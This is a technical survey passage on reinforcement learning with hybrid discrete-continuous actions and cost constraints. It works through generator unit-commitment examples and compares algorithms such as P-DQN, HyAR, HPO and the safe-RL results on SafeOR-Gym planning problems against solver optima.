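| Unit A | Unit B | Possible total output | Cost of supplying 45 MW |
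|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 MW | Impossible |
| On | Off | 60–100 MW | Impossible |
| Off | On | 10–50 MW | 1,800 |
| On | On | 70–150 MW | Impossible |

The answer is to run B alone. Larger problems have too many on/off patterns to list, so a common first step is relaxation, which lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. If A is 0.45 on, its limits shrink to 27 and 45 MW, and it can supply the whole demand at a cost of 0.45 × 400 + 45 × 20 = 1,080. This is the cheapest relaxed solution because each megawatt-hour costs 24 from A, with the fixed charge spread over its full capacity, and 40 from B.

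A generator cannot be 45% on, and the relaxed solution has both switches in the wrong position. Rounding 0.45 down to 0 leaves both units off and supplies no power. Rounding it up to 1 forces A to produce at least 60 MW, which is 15 MW too much. That plan costs 1,600, less than the true optimum of 1,800, so a score based only on cost would rank an infeasible plan above the best feasible one.

Relaxation is still useful to a solver. Every real plan is also a relaxed plan, so no real plan can cost less than the relaxed optimum of 1,080. The solver can then fix one switch at a time and relax the rest. The best cost with A off is 1,800, and no solution exists with A on, so 1,800 is optimal.

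The permissible outputs also form separate regions. If demand rises to 50 MW, B supplies all of it at a cost of 2,000. No combination can supply 55 MW. At 60 MW, A must supply all of it, and the cost falls to 1,600. A policy whose outputs changed gradually from 50 MW on B to 60 MW on A would pass through combinations such as 30 MW on A and 25 MW on B, but A cannot run at 30 MW.

Masson and colleagues found a similar jump in soccer. The best shot goes to the left or right of the goalkeeper, never straight at them, so the best aim can change abruptly from one side to the other. They gave the agent separate actions for shooting left and shooting right, so that one simple rule could pick the side and another could set the aim.

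### What makes these decisions hard

The number of possible sequences of choices does not reliably show how hard a problem is. An episode of CartPole with 500 binary choices has 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Two generators that an operator can switch every hour for a day have only 2⁴⁸ on/off schedules, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. CartPole would be far harder by this measure, but a threshold rule with four gains gets a perfect score on it.

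CartPole is easy because both pushes are available in every state, a later push can usually correct a bad one, and similar states mostly require the same push. Generator decisions are harder when an early choice restricts later ones.

Suppose both units are running and B, once switched off, must stay off for two hours. Demand is 80 MW in the first hour and 120 MW in the second. In the first hour, running A alone costs 2,000, while running A at 70 MW and B at 10 MW costs 2,200. Switching B off therefore saves 200, but A can produce only 100 MW, so supply falls 20 MW short of demand in the second hour. Keeping B on costs 5,400 over the two hours and meets demand in both.

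A minimum up-time causes the opposite problem. If A has to run for at least two hours after starting, an operator who starts it to meet 80 MW must take at least 60 MW from it in the next hour, even if demand has fallen to 45 MW. This also makes learning by trial and error harder, because one random start of a generator can make the next hour's demand impossible to match, whereas a random push in CartPole seldom matters.

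The number of choices does matter to an algorithm that learns about each combination separately.

### The usual test games

Researchers have mostly tested hybrid-action algorithms on small games. Masson and colleagues introduced two of these, Platform and Goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) used Half Field Offense, a simplified version of the RoboCup soccer simulation.

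| Game | Discrete actions and their parameters | Reward | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Run, hop or leap (one distance each) | Share of the course covered | Reaching the goal, touching an enemy or falling into a gap |
| Goal | Kick to a point (two coordinates), shoot left or shoot right (one position each) | 50 for a goal; otherwise minus the ball's final distance from the goal | A goal, a save or the ball leaving the field |
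| Half Field Offense | Dash or kick (power and direction), turn or tackle (direction) | Getting closer to the ball, reaching it, moving it towards the goal and scoring | A goal, the ball leaving the field or 500 steps |

Later experiments that use Half Field Offense without an opponent drop the tackle action, so each of the three games has three discrete actions. In all three, the agent may take any action within its range, and a bad action only leads to a poor result. In their usual form, the games have no cost signal. Falling into a gap in Platform only ends the episode, as a fall does in Humanoid.

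Half Field Offense is nevertheless hard to learn. Hausknecht and Stone had to reward the agent for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal, because random play almost never scores. They combined all these aims into one number, as the standard tasks do.

### Discretising and relaxing hybrid actions

The simplest way to use an existing algorithm is to replace each continuous range with a list of levels. With ten levels per parameter, Half Field Offense has 100 dashes, 10 turns, 10 tackles and 100 kicks, or 220 actions. With 100 levels, it has 20,200. Ten generators that can each be off or at one of ten levels have 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion. A network can avoid listing every combination by choosing each generator's level separately, but that makes the generators harder to coordinate. A coarse grid can also leave out the correct value. With 10 MW steps, unit B could produce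 40 or 50 MW but not the required 45.

Hausknecht and Stone instead made every part of the action continuous. Their network outputs a score for each of the four discrete actions and values for all six parameters. The agent takes the action with the highest score and uses the parameters that belong to it. This method, which later papers call PA-DDPG, is a relaxation. Taking the highest score always produces a permissible action in the game, but relaxing the generators' switches does not guarantee a permissible result.

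The parameters also needed limits. Without limits, their values routinely went out of range after a few hundred updates, and would soon have become enormous if training had continued. Hausknecht and Stone shrank each update as a parameter approached the end of its range and reversed the update's direction beyond it. This keeps a kick's power between 0 and 100, but it cannot make several parameters add up to a required total.

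Their best agents scored on an empty goal more reliably than the 2012 RoboCup champion program, though more slowly. The approach worked much less well in other games, where it tended to settle early on a poor policy.

### P-DQN and the false-gradient problem

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, P-DQN, works with the hybrid action directly. It combines two networks:

1. The parameter network proposes a value xₖ for every discrete action k in the current state s.
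2. The Q-network estimates Q(s, k, xₖ), the return the agent can expect if it takes action k with those parameters and then acts as well as it can.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
4. Training makes the Q-network's estimates more accurate and adjusts the parameter network to raise the sum of the estimates.

The value of an action should depend only on its own parameters. But P-DQN's Q-network receives the parameters of every action at once, so its estimate for running can change when the proposed length of a leap changes. Bester, James and Konidaris (2019), in *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*, showed how this distorts learning. With three actions, the signal for adjusting x₁ is

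∂Q₁/∂x₁ + ∂Q₂/∂x₁ + ∂Q₃/∂x₁

Only the first term should be nonzero, and Bester and colleagues call the other two false gradients. The Q-network updates its estimate for an action only from experience with that action, so it never learns what an unused parameter would have done. In the generator example, the estimated value of running B alone could change with the output planned for A, even though A would be off.

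The error can also change which action the agent takes. In one Platform state, the agent should run, and leaping would kill it. Early in training, changing only the leap distance altered the estimates for all three actions enough to make the agent choose badly. After 80,000 episodes, P-DQN made the right choice whatever the leap distance, though its estimates still varied.

Bester and colleagues' fix, MP-DQN, runs the Q-network once for each discrete action, with every other action's parameters set to zero, and keeps only that action's estimate from each pass. The passes can run as one batch, so the extra work is small with three actions. But the work grows in proportion to the number of actions, and ten on/off switches would need 1,024 passes.

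### Hybrid SAC and the results on the games

Delalleau and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random so that it continues to explore. Their version, Hybrid SAC, sets separate bonuses for randomness in the discrete and continuous parts of an action, because with a single bonus one part could dominate and leave the other with too little exploration.

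A designer must also decide which parts of the action should depend on each other. Four buttons can be treated as one choice among 16 combinations or as four separate on/off choices. Separate choices need fewer network outputs but make it harder to learn coordinated presses. Delalleau and colleagues point out that separate choices can still represent any deterministic policy, which is enough for an ordinary Markov decision process.

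But a constrained problem may need a random policy. Suppose the best one runs generator A alone half the time and generator B alone the other half. Deciding each generator by a separate coin toss would leave both off a quarter of the time and turn both on another quarter.

The table combines Bester and colleagues' results with those of Delalleau and colleagues, who reused their evaluation code. Each figure is an average over 30 trained agents. Q-PAMDP, Masson and colleagues' method, alternates between learning the discrete choice and learning the parameters.

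| Algorithm | Platform: share of course covered | Goal: scoring rate | Half Field Offense: scoring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-PAMDP | 79% | 45% | 0% |
| PA-DDPG | 28% | 1% | 88% |
| P-DQN | 96% | 70% | 88% |
| MP-DQN | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Hybrid SAC | 98% | 73% | 64% |

Removing the false gradients improved P-DQN's results by only two to nine percentage points. Xiong and colleagues had also reported a 99% scoring rate on Half Field Offense, higher than MP-DQN's, with 24 copies of P-DQN gathering experience in parallel. Delalleau and colleagues tried the multi-pass design in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

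Hybrid SAC's low score on Half Field Offense calls for similar caution, because MP-DQN learned partly from the full returns of completed episodes, and its rate dropped to 51% without them. Delalleau and colleagues also trained Hybrid SAC to drive a car in a commercial Ubisoft game, where the hand brake helped it stay on the road at high speed. The decision was still small, with one switch and two continuous controls.

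### Scaling to more combinations

*HyAR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game called Hard Move to test larger sets of choices. The agent tries to reach a target area using n actuators spaced evenly around it. It chooses which actuators to turn on, with 2ⁿ possible combinations, and sets continuous values for the movement.

Their algorithm, HyAR, first learns a compact code for hybrid actions. Each discrete action gets a short list of numbers, and a neural network compresses the continuous parameters into a second list. The policy chooses a point in this coded space, then HyAR finds the discrete action with the nearest code and a decoder recovers the parameters. HyAR also trains the code to predict how an action will change the state, so actions with similar effects end up close together. An ordinary algorithm for continuous actions can then learn in the coded space.

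*CHDP* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two cooperating policies, one for the discrete choice and one for the parameters. Both are diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into an action. Such a policy can represent several very different good actions, whereas a single bell curve tends to average them. Like HyAR, CHDP uses a learned code for the discrete choices. It passes the chosen code to the parameter policy.

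Liu and colleagues compared success rates over five runs. To make the comparison fairer, they used versions of the older algorithms that learn with TD3, a more recent method for continuous control.

| Actuators | On/off patterns | PA-DDPG with TD3 | P-DQN with TD3 | HyAR | CHDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 63.9% | 79.7% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 9.8% | 31.1% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| 8 | 256 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
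| 10 | 1,024 | 10.3% | 3.3% | 69.0% | 79.8% |

The older algorithms fail as the number of patterns grows, even though the game changes little. A learned code can exploit the patterns' structure, so their number alone is again a poor measure of difficulty.

CHDP's largest lead over HyAR was 19.3 percentage points (79.5% to 60.2%) on Hard Goal, a more complex version of Goal. On the other seven tasks, its lead ranged from 1.6 to 10.8 points. The lead with ten actuators is less certain than it appears, because Liu and colleagues left out a version of HyAR that Li and colleagues had reported scoring 0.82 on that task.

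Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CHDP to see what each contributed. Removing the learned code reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 11.1% with six actuators, but only from 75.9% to 71.0% on Hard Goal. CHDP normally updates the discrete policy first, then trains the parameter policy on the resulting choices. When they instead updated both at once, success on Hard Goal fell to 32.8%, but there was little effect with six actuators. Handling many discrete options and coordinating them with continuous values are therefore separate difficulties, and a benchmark can test one without the other.

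### Using the simulator's equations

PPO, the learning algorithm from the earlier experiments, tries slightly random actions and makes those that precede good returns more likely. When an action contains dozens of numbers, it is hard to tell from a single return which of them helped. If the simulator's equations are smooth, a program can instead calculate how a small change in each number would affect the total cost. This calculation doesn't work for a switch, because a switch cannot change by a small amount.

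Hybrid Policy Optimization (HPO), introduced in *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2026), combines the two approaches. Once the sequence of discrete choices is fixed, the total cost is a smooth function of the continuous ones, so HPO calculates their effect through the simulator. It trains the discrete policy by trial and error, and adds a cross term to account for how continuous choices change later states and therefore later discrete choices.

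One of their test problems involves a retailer who decides in each period whether to place an order, which has a fixed charge, and how much of each product to buy. PPO and HPO learned at similar speeds with few products. As the number of products rose towards 60, PPO needed many more updates, while the number HPO needed grew much more slowly. But with a small batch of training scenarios, HPO also failed to reach the target when there were 50 or more products.

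The difference was larger on a control problem in which the agent picks one of several modes and sets a vector of forces. With more than 24 forces, the typical PPO run never came within 10% of the best result. HPO came within 5% even with 48 forces.

The method needs a simulator with known equations that can replay the same random events, such as customer demand, under different policies. This is realistic for some planning problems but rules out black-box simulators. The experiments also included only small discrete decisions, either a yes-or-no order or a choice among at most eight modes, and had no safety limits.

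### Hybrid games with a cost signal

Some newer versions of the hybrid games do have a cost signal. Yan tested four of them, called Moving, Sliding, HardMove and Parking, following earlier work on a constrained algorithm called CHPO. Yan's own algorithm, H-CVPO, starts from the current policy π and calculates a target policy q for each mode m and continuous action x:

q(m, x) ∝ π(m, x) × exp[ (Q_r(m, x) − λQ_c(m, x)) / η ]

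Q_r and Q_c are the predicted total reward and total cost, λ weights the cost as in the Lagrangian method, and η controls how sharply the target favours the best actions. The algorithm then fits the policy network to this target, with separate limits on how far the discrete and continuous parts may change in one update.

Yan used three cost limits on each game. H-CVPO met the limit in 10 of the 12 cases and had the highest average reward in all 12. With only three seeds, some results were very uncertain. On Parking under the strictest limit, the average reward was 23.3 with a standard deviation of 26.9, and the average cost was 1.06 against a limit of 1.0.

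These games combine hybrid actions with a cost limit, which no standard task does. They test movement, inertia, large sets of modes and collision avoidance, but they don't require several outputs to match a demand, and their limits apply to average cost.

### Can a designer split the problem in two?

A designer can avoid hybrid actions by letting a learner choose the switches and an optimiser calculate the amounts. Once the learner has set the generators' switches, finding the cheapest outputs is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. With both units on and a demand of 120 MW, the cheapest outputs are 100 MW from A and 20 MW from B. The learner chooses from only four actions, the on/off combinations of the two units.

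Masson and colleagues show formally that a PAMDP becomes an ordinary decision problem with discrete actions if a fixed rule sets the parameters. Any algorithm that can run on CartPole can then run on it. This weakens the criticism that the standard tasks lack hybrid actions. The optimiser also makes the outputs add up exactly whenever the switch settings make this possible, which a neural network by itself cannot guarantee.

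But the optimiser cannot fix a bad choice of switches. At 45 MW, three of the four patterns leave it with no solution, so the designer still needs a way to exclude or correct them. When B has to stay off for two hours, the optimiser correctly calculates that running A alone costs 2,000 in the first hour, but the learner's decision to switch B off causes a shortage in the second.

Amounts can have delayed effects too. In Alvo and colleagues' retail problem, an order arrives after a delay, so its quantity does not affect the current period's cost. Minimising only this cost would therefore give an optimiser no basis for choosing a quantity. It would need a forecast of later demand or a learned estimate of what stock will be worth.

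Experiments suggest that the discrete and continuous parts of a policy can learn in turns, as long as each adapts to the other. Masson and colleagues' alternating method covered 50% to 65% of the Platform course, while a method that adjusted everything at once covered 10%. Alternating was still difficult because a slightly longer leap could bring the next platform within reach and suddenly change the value of every discrete choice. Wei, Wicke and Luke argued in *Hierarchical Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2018) that training both policies together needs less experience than alternating between them.

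Alvo and colleagues found conditions under which separate training works well. They proved that the cross term in HPO shrinks towards zero as the discrete policy approaches the best response to the continuous one. Dropping the term usually worsened results on the retail problem by no more than 2%, though by 7% in one case, and it improved results on the control problem. Two teams could therefore refine the parts separately once the discrete policy is good, but the proof doesn't help them find a good discrete policy.

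A benchmark with only discrete actions could test the learner's half of a split system if some patterns of switches were forbidden and early choices restricted later ones. In CartPole, the agent can always choose either push, whatever it chose before.

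## How do safe learning algorithms fare on planning and scheduling problems?

Operations research is the applied mathematics of planning, scheduling and allocating resources. Its problems often have strict rules and early choices that restrict later ones, and companies usually solve them with optimisation software. In SafeOR-Gym, Ramanujam and colleagues turned nine of these problems into reinforcement-learning environments with a cost signal. The 2026 journal version tests eight safe learning algorithms, including several that researchers have also run on simulated robots.

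On five of the nine problems, at least one algorithm kept its cost below 25 and came within 35% of the best possible reward. No algorithm did both on the other four.

### Nine problems with a known best answer

| Problem | What the agent decides | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unit commitment | Which generators run and how much each produces | Switching too soon, changing output too fast, overloading lines |
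| Grid expansion | How many generators to build in each region, and how much power flows between regions | Building too many generators, failing to meet demand |
| Grid storage | Generator output, battery use, deliberate power cuts and voltage angles | Exceeding limits, power flows that don't balance |
| Maintenance | When to service compressors, how hard to run them and how much gas to buy | Late, early or interrupted servicing, supply that doesn't match demand |
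| Inventory | How much to order on each supply route | Orders, stocks or backlogs beyond their limits |
| Blending | Purchases, flows between tanks, and sales | Overfull or empty tanks, filling and emptying a tank at once, poor-quality product |
| Batch scheduling | The batch size of each production task | Stocks beyond their limits, use of busy equipment, infeasible batch sizes |
| Batch scheduling with machine assignment | The batch size of each task on each machine | The same |
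| Air separation | A mix of past production patterns, chosen every hour | Overfull storage, unmet daily demand |

Ramanujam and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the highest reward possible in SafeOR-Gym without breaking any rule. The MuJoCo tasks have no known maximum for comparison, so a return of 6,000 on Humanoid doesn't show how much better a policy could do.

The test cases are small. Unit commitment has five generators and 24 hourly decisions, blending has four tanks and six periods, and the batch-scheduling plant has three tasks and three machines. Most are also deterministic, and the agent receives accurate forecasts. The exception is a second version of the maintenance problem, in which compressors can fail up to two days early.

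### One hour of unit commitment

Each hour, the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1 for each generator. The environment converts one into an on/off status and the other into a power output in megawatts, then processes the decision in four steps.

1. **Switches.** If the agent tries to switch a generator before its minimum time on or off has passed, the environment keeps it as it was.
2. **Outputs.** Ramp limits restrict how much a generator's output can change in an hour. If the agent asks for more, the environment makes the largest permitted change. Generators that are off produce nothing.
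3. **Cost.** The environment charges a penalty P for each forbidden switch, and P for each megawatt by which a request exceeded a ramp limit.
4. **Reward.** The environment adds up the costs of fuel, start-ups and shutdowns, along with penalties for unmet demand and for too little spare capacity. The reward is minus this total.

The first two steps are examples of action repair, in which the environment replaces an infeasible action with a feasible one before carrying it out.

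In the earlier example, generator A produces 60 to 100 MW at a cost of 400 plus 20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B produces 10 to 50 MW at 40 per megawatt-hour. Suppose A started an hour ago, must run for at least three hours, and is producing 60 MW. B is producing 20 MW and can change its output by at most 15 MW an hour. Demand in the next hour is 50 MW. The agent decides to switch A off and raise B to 50 MW, which would meet demand exactly, at a cost of 2,000.

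Both requests break a rule. The environment keeps A on, at 60 MW if that was the output the policy gave for it, and raises B only to 35 MW. The result is

cost = P × 1 + P × 15 = 16P

reward = −(400 + 20 × 60 + 40 × 35) = −3,000

assuming that there is enough spare capacity. The generators now supply 95 MW when customers need 50. The environment has no penalty for this surplus beyond the fuel it wastes, so it is more lenient than a real grid, where supply and demand have to balance.

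If demand had been 110 MW, the same outputs would have left a shortage of 15 MW, which would lower the reward but add nothing to the cost. A policy could therefore fail to meet demand in every hour and still have a cost of zero. Ramanujam and colleagues explain that they penalise failures that are not critical to safety, such as late deliveries, through the reward, and reserve the cost for safety-critical rules and physical limits. But they treat unmet demand inconsistently, since it counts towards the cost in the grid expansion, maintenance and air separation problems.

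Action repair also changes what the cost measures. Generator B never exceeds its ramp limit in the simulation, so the cost reflects the changes the agent requested rather than the generator's actual output. Similarly, compressors in the maintenance problem never run past their failure date, because the environment automatically starts any overdue servicing. The same checks could provide similar protection in a real plant. Without them, the requests that add to the cost would reach the machines.

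Repair can also make learning harder. Whether the agent requests 36 MW or 50 MW from B, it gets 35 MW and the same reward. Only the cost shows that 36 MW was closer to being feasible.

### Results against the optimum

The table shows average rewards over ten evaluation episodes, with costs in brackets. DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-PID both adjust a penalty weight and, unlike the other three algorithms, learn from stored experience.

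| Problem | Optimum | TRPO-Lagrangian | CRPO | CPO | SAC-PID | DDPG-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit commitment | −197,258 | −218,334 (9.2) | −236,989 (8.6) | −236,553 (5.6) | −221,922 (41.7) | −337,153 (108) |
| Grid expansion | −267.7 | −352 (0) | −298 (0) | −313 (0) | −403 (10,725) | −19 (689,140) |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 (0) | 7,599 (0) | 7,303 (0) | 5,556 (0) | −4,858 (0) |
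| Blending | About 1,800 | 0.03 (190) | 0.03 (200) | 0 (190) | 225 (33,101) | 0 (32,763) |
| Batch scheduling | 363.78 | −12 (71) | −33 (71) | −31 (71) | −15 (83) | −48 (84) |

On unit commitment, TRPO-Lagrangian's schedule was 11% more expensive than the optimum and violated the constraints slightly. FOCOPS's schedule was 12% more expensive than the optimum, with a reward of −220,312, but violated no constraints. An operator would probably accept the extra 1% to avoid any forbidden requests.

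P3O also had a cost of zero, but its reward was −556,101, nearly three times as bad as the optimum. Unmet demand lowers the reward without adding to the cost, so this policy may have left many customers without power.

A second version of unit commitment has the same number of generators but spreads them over a network with limited transmission lines. On it, TRPO-Lagrangian's reward was −553,465, far worse than CRPO's −313,897 at zero cost. An algorithm's rank on one power-system problem therefore poorly predicts its rank on a similar one.

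Only TRPO-Lagrangian stayed under the cost limit on the deterministic maintenance problem, with a cost of 19.9. CRPO slightly exceeded it, at 25.6. On grid storage, SAC-Lagrangian and five other algorithms had costs close to zero, but only SAC-Lagrangian came within 35% of the optimum.

In the inventory problem, all eight algorithms had a cost of zero, but their rewards ranged from 7,599 to −14,387. Even the best reward was 33% below the optimum, just inside the 35% allowance.

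Ramanujam and colleagues also tried two textbook rules on the inventory problem. The first orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, and earned 10,949, within 3% of the optimum. The second orders enough to bring stock back up to a target, and earned 7,610, about the same as CRPO. The first rule beat every learned policy by a wide margin. A simple rule also scores well on CartPole, but on inventory the learning algorithms fell far short of the best result.

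The 35% allowance helps separate partial success from complete failure, but it is generous for an industry that already has good solvers, where a schedule costing 35% more than necessary would be hard to justify. Ten evaluation episodes add little certainty, because in a deterministic problem they mostly repeat the same result. They also don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

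### Rewards that no safe policy can earn

On grid expansion, DDPG-Lagrangian's reward of −19 is much better than the optimum of −267.7. Its plan violated at least one constraint, whereas the optimum is the best reward for a plan that satisfies them all.

The reward in this problem is minus the cost of building generators and transmission lines. Building nothing would earn zero, the highest reward possible. The obligation to meet demand appears only in the cost signal. For each region with a shortage, the environment adds

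λ₀ + λ₂ × (shortage)²

where λ₀ is a fixed charge and λ₂ sets the weight on the size of the shortage. DDPG-Lagrangian spent about 7% of what the cheapest adequate plan would cost and left large shortages, for a total cost of 689,140. The figure is so large partly because the formula squares each shortage, so it is not a count of violations and isn't comparable with costs on other problems. All the environments use the same limit of 25, although their costs mix counts, squared amounts and quantities in different units.

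Something similar happened in the maintenance problem, where SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID both earned −274 with a cost of 11,461. TRPO-Lagrangian's safe result of −1,273 is within 35% of the optimum, so the optimum is at best −1,273 ÷ 1.35, or about −943. The two SAC policies therefore spent less than a third as much as the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints.

Ramanujam and colleagues nevertheless rank these two policies as the best performers on that problem, because of how they combine reward and cost. They first select the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those for which no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower cost. By this test, DDPG-Lagrangian is efficient on grid expansion despite its enormous shortages, because nothing else earned as much. They then calculate

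score = α × reward − (1 − α) × cost

with reward and cost rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each problem. The weight α runs from 0, where only cost matters, to 1, where only reward matters. The best performer is the algorithm with the highest score over the largest part of this range.

In scores calculated from the published averages for maintenance, TRPO-Lagrangian leads when α is below about 0.36, FOCOPS leads from there to about 0.60, and the two SAC methods lead above that. The SAC methods win because they lead over the largest part of the range, about 40%, and the calculation does not use the limit of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high rewards. Safety Gym's ranking, which puts feasible policies ahead of all others, would have placed TRPO-Lagrangian first.

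### Are mixed-integer decisions to blame?

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms perform poorly on problems with mixed-integer variables or nonlinear, nonconvex constraints. A constraint is nonconvex if blending two permitted decisions can produce a forbidden one. They argue that in such problems a small change to an action can suddenly make it infeasible or start a different sequence of tasks, which makes gradual learning unstable.

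The results only partly fit this explanation. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one algorithm met both the 35% criterion and the cost criterion. The training times are for TRPO-Lagrangian.

| Problem | Whole-number choices in the action | Steps per episode | Training time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit commitment | On/off switches | 24 | 4.4 hours | Yes |
| Maintenance | Whether to service each compressor | 31 | 34 minutes | Yes |
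| Grid expansion | Number of generators to build | 10 | 19 minutes | Yes |
| Inventory | None | 30 | 49 minutes | Yes |
| Grid storage | None | 24 | 52 minutes | Yes |
| Blending | None | 6 | 1.2 hours | No |
| Batch scheduling | None | 30 | 7 minutes | No |
| Batch scheduling with machine assignment | None | 30 | 8 minutes | No |
| Air separation | None | 168 | 2.4 hours | No |

All three problems with explicit whole-number choices are in the solved group, so a few such choices in the action are not enough to make these algorithms fail.

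Ramanujam and colleagues could fairly reply that the unsolved problems contain hidden yes-or-no choices. A batch task either doesn't run or runs at or above its minimum size, and a blending tank can't fill and empty at the same time. An optimisation model needs whole-number variables to express these rules, even though the agent outputs only amounts. However, unit commitment needs such variables too.

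Blending involves a hidden choice between filling and emptying each tank. If a tank does both in the same period, the environment cancels all its outflows. An untrained agent that picks flows at random will send some material into nearly every tank in nearly every period, so the environment cancels the outflows and no product reaches the sales tanks. To make a sale, the agent has to cut every inflow to a tank almost exactly to zero while keeping an outflow open.

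This would explain why most algorithms earned about zero. It is also consistent with the training records. CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian eliminated their inventory violations, but their violations of the fill-or-empty rule rose during training and stayed high. An explicit switch between filling and emptying might make blending easier, because the agent could then obey the rule with one choice. If so, the lack of a discrete action would be part of the problem, but Ramanujam and colleagues didn't test a version with such a switch.

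Blending is also nonlinear. The quality of the liquid in a tank is the average quality of what flowed in, weighted by the amounts, so the effect of one flow depends on all the others. The experiments don't separate the effect of this nonlinearity from that of the fill-or-empty rule.

The failure on batch scheduling may come partly from how the environment translates actions. It maps the policy's output to a batch size between the task's minimum and maximum, so if the minimum is above zero, the policy has no ordinary way to choose not to start the task. If a machine is busy, the environment reduces the batch to zero and adds the size of the correction to the cost. An agent could therefore incur costs for lack of a way to wait. Four algorithms finished with a cost of exactly 71, although their rewards ranged from −12 to −33, which suggests that they may have reached a minimum cost built into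 the environment. A published figure for the lowest possible cost under this translation would show whether they did.

Batch scheduling also had the shortest training times, and Ramanujam and colleagues observed that learning on it was slow. Longer training might have helped, although grid expansion was solved with only 19 minutes of training.

Air separation is the clearest counterexample. The agent chooses weights for a set of past production patterns, and the environment rescales the weights to add up to 1. Any blend of permitted production levels is itself permitted, yet the lowest cost was 11,748. The long episodes and daily deadlines are more likely causes, since the agent makes 24 hourly decisions before it learns whether it has met that day's demand.

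The nine problems differ in their rules, episode lengths, penalties and amounts of training, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. A better test would change a single feature. For example, one could fix the switches in unit commitment at their optimal settings, so that the agent chooses only the outputs, and see how much of the 11% gap disappears.

### A test of one cause with 51 generators

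Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, isolated one cause in a much larger version of unit commitment. The benchmark comes from an Electric Power Research Institute competition. It is based on the Irish grid and has 51 generators scheduled over 72 hours. The agent decides only when each generator is on or off, and a separate program calculates how much power each one produces.

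PPO and a second standard algorithm, trained from scratch, produced schedules that cost 39% to 64% more than the optimum and ran about twice as many generators as necessary. A simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first came within 7% of the optimal cost, or within 24% after adding a penalty for unmet demand.

Pramita and O'Sullivan found that the agent runs too many generators to protect against its own random errors during training. This is more specific than the usual explanation for such gaps, the difficulty of coordinating many on/off decisions. In training, the agent decides each switch separately and with some randomness, so it sometimes turns off a generator that it needs. If it needs 20 generators and each has a 1% chance of being off by accident, the chance that at least one is off in a given hour is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Under the benchmark's penalty of $12,533 per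 megawatt-hour, losing 100 MW for an hour adds about $1.25 million, while starting a spare generator costs at most about $46,000, plus fuel. Running extra generators is therefore sensible while the agent acts randomly, but it continues to do so after the randomness stops.

Several experiments support this. When Pramita and O'Sullivan added random switching to the training of a policy that ran few spare generators, the policy began to run more of them. The trained agents also did better than the simple rule when both faced similar random errors. Simplifying the reward did not eliminate the excess spare generators.

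They then trained PPO to imitate optimal schedules before letting it learn from its own experience in small updates. The resulting policy came within 2.6% of the optimum, or about 5% when the penalty for unmet demand is included. A neural network can therefore represent a good schedule for 51 generators, and much of the original gap came from how the agent explored. This method requires solving many examples with an optimiser first.

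The same effect could explain part of the 11% gap in SafeOR-Gym, where shortages also lower the reward and most of the algorithms explore by adding randomness to each number separately. Ramanujam and colleagues don't report how many generators their policies ran, so this is a guess. The percentages from the two studies also aren't directly comparable. Pramita and O'Sullivan found that the reported result shifts by up to 3.6% depending on how the outputs are calculated, and by up to 9% depending on which parts of the power system the optimum includes.

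They also fixed the switches their policy was most confident about and let a solver choose the rest. This made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, and the schedules were within 0.10% to 0.25% of the best solution on average. The solver still enforced every rule it could express.

### Algorithms for hybrid actions and cost limits

All eight algorithms in SafeOR-Gym output only continuous numbers, and the environment rounds some of these to whole numbers. In the maintenance problem, an output of 0.49 means "keep running" and 0.51 means "stop for servicing". The suite therefore shows how well continuous-control algorithms perform when some of their outputs are rounded, but not how well an algorithm designed for hybrid actions would perform.

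Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2025) developed *CHPO*, an algorithm that handles both hybrid actions and cost limits. They add a cost limit to the parameterised-action problem of Masson and colleagues to form a constrained parameterised-action Markov decision process. According to Yan, CHPO optimises reward when the policy is within its cost limit and reduces cost when it is not, much as CRPO does for ordinary actions.

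Zhou and colleagues prove that CHPO converges to the optimal solution while satisfying its constraints. Yan describes the guarantee more narrowly, as a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best reward and how far its expected cost exceeds the limit after a finite number of updates. Such a bound limits the excess but can still allow some during training, which matters if the agent learns on real equipment. Zhou and colleagues report that CHPO performed competitively on several tasks in experiments.

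A simpler approach is to add a cost penalty to an existing hybrid algorithm. Yan did this with P-DQN and with HPPO, a version of PPO with separate discrete and continuous parts, to compare them with H-CVPO. Either could in principle run on SafeOR-Gym's five-generator problem, where the switches have only 32 combinations. With 51 generators, there would be 2⁵¹ combinations, far too many to treat as separate actions.

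Even an ideal algorithm for mixed discrete-continuous decisions would not solve every problem in the suite. The air separation and inventory problems have no discrete decisions, and the blending problem's action would have to be redesigned before such an algorithm could help.

### Cost signals in other planning suites

Other suites had already brought planning problems into reinforcement learning. OR-Gym covers supply chains and classic problems such as packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. SustainGym includes electric-vehicle charging and data-centre scheduling. Both have some environments with discrete and continuous variables, so they included mixed decisions before SafeOR-Gym did.

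| Suite or study | Actions | How it handles broken rules | Separate cost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Gym | Discrete, continuous or both | Cuts values back to their limits and lowers the reward | No |
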